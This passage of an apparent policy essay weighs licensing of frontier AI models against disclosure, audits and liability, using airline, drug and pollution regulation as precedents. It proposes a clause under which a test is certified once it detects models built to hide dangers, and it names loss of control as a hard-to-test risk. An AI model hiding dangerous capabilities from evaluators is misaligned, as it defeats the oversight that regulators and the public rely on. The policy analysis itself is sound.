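Companies that hold licences may use the licensing system to keep competitors out. From 1938 an American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had to find that "public convenience and necessity" required the airline's service. Existing airlines could argue that passengers already had enough flights. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the main domestic market, and approved none. Congress began phasing out these controls in 1978 but kept safety certification, and flying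 continued to get safer.

An AI law could copy that distinction by forbidding the regulator to consider whether the market needs another model. Companies with lawyers and test data ready would still have an advantage, but the rule would remove the most direct way of using a licence against a rival.

The leading AI companies' recent proposals also point to a different kind of capture, in which companies, at least in 2026, have more to gain from weak oversight than from a strict licence that shuts out competitors. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would give officials no power to block a model, and Anthropic's draft would require them to persuade a judge first. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

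Other licences have a mixed safety record. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing concluded that most research had found no improvement in quality or safety, while prices usually rose. But D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early American laws requiring midwives to have a licence cut maternal deaths by about 7%.

Drug approval shows the benefits and drawbacks of licensing more clearly. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that a new drug worked, and the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to 16, though some of that fall probably had other causes. The FDA also reviewed 3,443 products already on the market and judged 1,051 of them ineffective, so the old system had let companies sell many drugs that didn't work. Congress could demand proof because researchers already had a good test, the controlled trial, whereas AI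 regulators would start without an equivalent.

### Small developers and open models

Guha and colleagues warn that burdens on researchers and open developers could slow public understanding of AI, because much of that understanding comes from models outsiders can examine. A licence also costs a small firm proportionately more, even when there is no fee, because someone has to prepare the application.

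Legislators can limit this damage. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, judged by their users and sales. A size threshold like this spares small firms, but it also misses any small firm with a dangerous model.

It does not answer the objection made on behalf of open models, because the largest companies also publish weights, and a regulator worried about an open release can do little except refuse it. The best reply is that refusal should depend on how much danger publication would add. If people can already download a model as dangerous as Heron, refusing to license the release of Heron's weights does little to protect anyone.

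Guha and colleagues also question whether the model is the right thing to control. They compare the fear of AI-designed viruses to a 2010 panic over synthetic biology, and suggest restricting the materials for making a weapon instead. That is a good idea with or without licensing, since it works against people whichever model they use, and even if they use none. But by 2025, o3 was outscoring virologists on practical questions, which weakens their premise that models mostly repeat what libraries contain. Restricting materials also does nothing about hacking, which requires only a computer.

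### False assurance and too few reviewers

Customers may take a licence to mean that a model is safe when the regulator has only failed to find a danger. Legislators can make this worse by protecting licence holders from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device blocked many claims by injured patients. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug's label did not block a claim that the warning was inadequate. The rulings differed largely because Congress had written the device and drug laws differently.

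An AI law should therefore make clear that a licence is no defence to a negligence claim. Developers would then have a reason to look for dangers that the regulator's tests had missed. The regulator should also publish which dangers it tested for, though hurried customers may notice only that the model is licensed.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix, but it affects every instrument. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors in Illinois at first, because financial auditors rarely understand AI safety and safety researchers rarely have audit experience. Courts need expert witnesses from the same small group. Guha and colleagues advise against a new super-agency because existing regulators, such as the FDA, already have expertise in their fields. Their argument is persuasive for hospital software, but no such regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that breaks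 into computers.

A shortage of specialists does more harm under licensing than under disclosure, audits or liability, because every unfinished review delays a release. But there are only about five leading developers, so an office with a few dozen good specialists could examine a large share of the important models.

### Writing the second step into the first law

Legislators can combine these instruments. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed pairing a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then go to court (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*). In both cases, the government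 would still have to find the danger before it could stop a model.

Another combination is to require disclosure now and a licence once the tests are good enough. American drug law developed in roughly this order. Congress required honest labels in 1906, safety filings before sale in 1938 and explicit approval in 1962. Nobody had planned this sequence, and Congress passed the 1938 law after a medicine killed more than 100 people and the 1962 law after the thalidomide disaster.

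Under today's state laws, each step would also require a new act. California's yearly review of its definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, can only produce recommendations, as can later reports by officials in New York and Illinois. Congress may intervene first. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would replace all three states' frontier safety rules with federal ones.

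A legislature that wanted the second step to happen would have to write it into the first law. Since 1813 the Supreme Court has let Congress make a rule take effect when an official finds that a stated fact is true. An invented clause might read:

> No person may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a licence covering each danger for which the Secretary has certified a test. The Secretary shall certify a test within 60 days after an independent team shows that the test detects at least 21 of 22 models built to hide the danger, and fails no more than one in ten safe models. If, by 1 January 2030, the Secretary has not certified a test for a danger listed in this Act, applicants shall prove by other evidence that their models are safe enough.

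The figure of 21 out of 22 guards against luck, because a test that caught only 80% of such models would score that high less than 5% of the time. The law would also need to fund building the 22 models.

The deadline matters because officials may avoid a finding that creates work and controversy. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to list hazardous air pollutants, and listing one required the agency to set a strict limit. By 1990 the agency had regulated only seven, and Congress wrote a list of 189 itself. A 1984 law on hazardous waste worked much better. It banned companies from burying untreated waste after fixed dates unless the agency had set treatment standards, and the agency issued the last major set on the day of the deadline. Congress could still postpone an AI deadline, as the EU did, but it would have to vote on it.

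The disclosure stage also has to produce the evidence for the licence. The state laws require only summaries of test results, but developers would need to give the regulator the full results, including how long the testers worked and which tools they used. They would also need to report thefts and near misses. Otherwise nobody could check whether models with high scores later caused more trouble than models with low ones.

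This sequence would probably produce a licence covering hacking, which is easier to test for, long before one covering loss of control. The least understood danger would therefore go without a licensing requirement for longest, perhaps until the 2030 deadline. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring a licence to publish the weights of the most capable models from the start, while requiring only disclosure for hosted models. Some refusals would be mistaken and would harm open developers, but the regulator could reverse them when better tests arrived.
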